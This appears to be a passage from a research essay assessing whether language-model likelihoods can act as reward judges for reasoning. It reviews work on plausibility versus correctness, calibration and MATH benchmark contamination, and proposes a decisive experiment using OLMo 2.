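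It is also unclear which score the experiment measured. The paper defines the score as the log-probability of each complete response, as in the endogenous reward. But it also describes placing the two responses in random order, labelled A and B, after two worked examples whose answers are A and B. The score would then be the probability of the next letter, which is closer to a verdict probability. The faults are also planted, as in the chat part of RM-Bench, where the endogenous reward did far better than on naturally occurring errors in mathematics.

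### Correct or merely plausible

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to treating base models as reasoners. A base model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and they argue that if the continuation is also valid reasoning, that is a coincidence. In their main example, the natural continuation of "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," is "Sam made dinner", which is valid. If the second sentence is changed to "Sam made dinner", the natural continuation becomes "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, because Sam could have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch.

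Two simple mechanisms found in language models are enough to produce both answers. One picks out the name that has occurred only once, and the other copies the words that followed this name earlier. Neither depends on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 7,600 prompts of each form. Most of the models gave the copied conclusion on most prompts of both forms. A judge that scored the invalid argument by its token probabilities would presumably rate it highly, since the model itself would have written the false conclusion.

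The experiment records only the model's first choice, so it is weaker evidence against likelihood judges than it appears. A model that gave the copied conclusion a probability of 0.9 after valid premises and 0.5 after invalid ones would write the same words in both cases, but a judge could still use the difference. The word "Therefore" also signals that a conclusion is coming, which makes "nothing follows" an unlikely continuation even for a model that can detect the fallacy. Chan and colleagues tested no Instruct models, so they don't show that post-training fixes the problem.

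A defender of the strong claim can reply that predicting expert text well requires modelling what makes it correct. Suppose a textbook contains "37 × 48 =". A model that gives all 9,000 four-digit numbers equal probability assigns 1776 a log-probability of −9.1. A model that can multiply assigns it one close to 0. Next-token training therefore rewards learning to multiply, even though nobody has labelled the answer as correct.

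Chan and colleagues respond that good textbooks also include wrong answers on purpose. They searched the public training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, and found worked examples of common mistakes in economics and statistics. After such a text, a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C", followed by an explanation of why C is wrong. This is a serious problem for the likelihood of the answer itself, but less of a problem for the verdict probability, because a model can predict the explanation well only if it has some information that C is wrong. Training on corrected mistakes might even help a model give verdicts.

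*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives the reply some theoretical support. The paper groups a model's possible answers by meaning and predicts that ordinary pretraining will make the probabilities of these groups well calibrated on material like the training data, as long as the model can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. The same theory predicts that calibration can fail in the two settings where most people would want to use a reasoning judge. One is after reinforcement learning. The other is step-by-step reasoning, where the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has done the reasoning.

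Li and colleagues in effect concede part of the objection when they explain that a response which occurs frequently in the training data will have a higher likelihood and therefore a higher reward. Such a reward measures plausibility, which matches correctness only if the corpus meets the expert assumption behind their proof. Pretraining probably does teach models a lot about correctness, since a trained readout of a base model's hidden states beat its answer likelihoods by 18 points on reasoning questions. But the likelihood of a finished text also depends on everything else that makes words predictable.

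### MATH problems in the training data

Likelihoods can also look like judgement because the model saw the test problems in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave base models the first 60 percent of each test problem and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
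|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the unfinished MATH-500 problems. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question word for word and solved it. Lucky guessing is a poor explanation, because the model failed to complete nearly all of the newer problems. The MATH problems were almost certainly in its training data.

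RewardMATH takes its problems from MATH500, and Du and colleagues' main judges are Instruct models from the same Qwen2.5 family. If a judge has memorized that the answer is 7, it may give 7 a high probability in the answer box whatever the reasoning before it. Answer confidence would then pick the correct solution without assessing the candidates. Memorization would help much less with whole-solution likelihoods, because the correct solutions in RewardMATH are rewrites that weren't in the judge's training data. This could partly explain why answer confidence did so much better than perplexity. It could also inflate the correlation of 0.83, since both measurements use MATH problems and a model that has memorized the answers will do better on both.

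Contamination also affects the reinforcement learning results. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but didn't help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model but didn't compare it with a random-reward run, so part of their gain on MATH-500 may not come from the endogenous reward. They also tested the model with Qwen's official chat template, which Wu and colleagues found lowers the base model's accuracy considerably, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the template. Memorization is a less likely explanation for their larger gain on Minerva Math, whose problems the model could hardly complete.

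Wu and colleagues generated a set of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, called RandomCalculation, to get problems that no model could have seen. Training on the 5-step and 10-step problems improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily when the rewards were accurate, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the success of random rewards on MATH-500. The comparison is imperfect because long decimal arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and exact answers were so rare that the researchers had to give partial credit. Still, the debate about likelihood judges needs tests on generated problems.

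Memorization can't explain all of the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B could complete few of the MATH-500 problems from memory, yet the untrained likelihoods of its Instruct version helped pick out correct MATH-500 solutions in Yuan and colleagues' test. Knowing the final answer is also of limited help in finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would follow one family of models throughout training. OLMo 2 would be a good choice because its corpus is public, so researchers can search it for test problems and instruction data. Instruction data matters because developers often mix questions with worked answers into pretraining, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge blurs the line between base and post-trained models. Ideally, the experimenters would also train a smaller model on the corpus with such material removed.

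They would then save copies of each model at several points in pretraining and after each stage of post-training, and have every copy judge the same solutions to newly generated problems. All copies should get the same worked examples in the prompt, so that a base model doesn't fail just because it misunderstands the task. Results should be reported separately for each of the six scores, since the evidence so far gives no reason to expect them to improve together.

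The solutions should vary independently in correctness and plausibility. In half of the pairs, the correct solution would use the usual method and the wrong one an odd method. In the other half, the correct solution would use the odd method, like the RewardMATH solution that turns a simple addition into 40². All solutions would have similar lengths, and each wrong one would contain a mistake that a model made naturally. A judge that responds only to plausibility would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, averaging about 50 percent. A judge that responds to correctness would score above 50 percent on both halves.

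Two additions to the experiment would test the other explanations. The experimenters could add some of the test problems and their answers to the training data of one copy, to measure how much memorization raises each score. They could also train an ordinary reward model from every saved copy, with the same labels. If the reward models from successive copies kept improving while the likelihood scores didn't, the model would be gaining knowledge during pretraining that its likelihoods don't reflect.

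The strong claim holds only if the likelihood scores pass 50 percent on the odd but correct solutions during pretraining and keep rising in subjects besides mathematics. If they passed it only after post-training began, the Instruct judges would owe their success to labels and feedback their developers had already paid for.
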